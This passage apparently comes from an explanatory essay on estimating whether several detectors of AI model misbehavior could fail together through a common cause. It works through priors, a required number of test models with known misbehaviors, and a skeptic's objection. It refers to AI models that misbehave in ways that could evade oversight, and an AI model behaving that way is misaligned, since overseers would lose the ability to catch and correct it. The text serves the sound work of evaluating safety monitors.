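The experts have to narrow their disagreement only in the middle case, and they can use the formula to calculate a target. With a prior of 30%, the common-cause share would have to be below about 2.3%. To support that with 95% confidence, the company would need to test about 130 models with known misbehaviors and have at least one of the five detectors catch the misbehavior in every model. Alternatively, it could keep the 5% estimate of the share and find evidence that lowers the prior to about 17%.

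A skeptic can reply that the ranges are also guesses and may not cover a common cause nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to distrust the lower end of the range, especially the 0.014% that assumes independence. It is a weaker objection to the decision in the last row, because a larger common cause would only strengthen the case against relying on the detectors.
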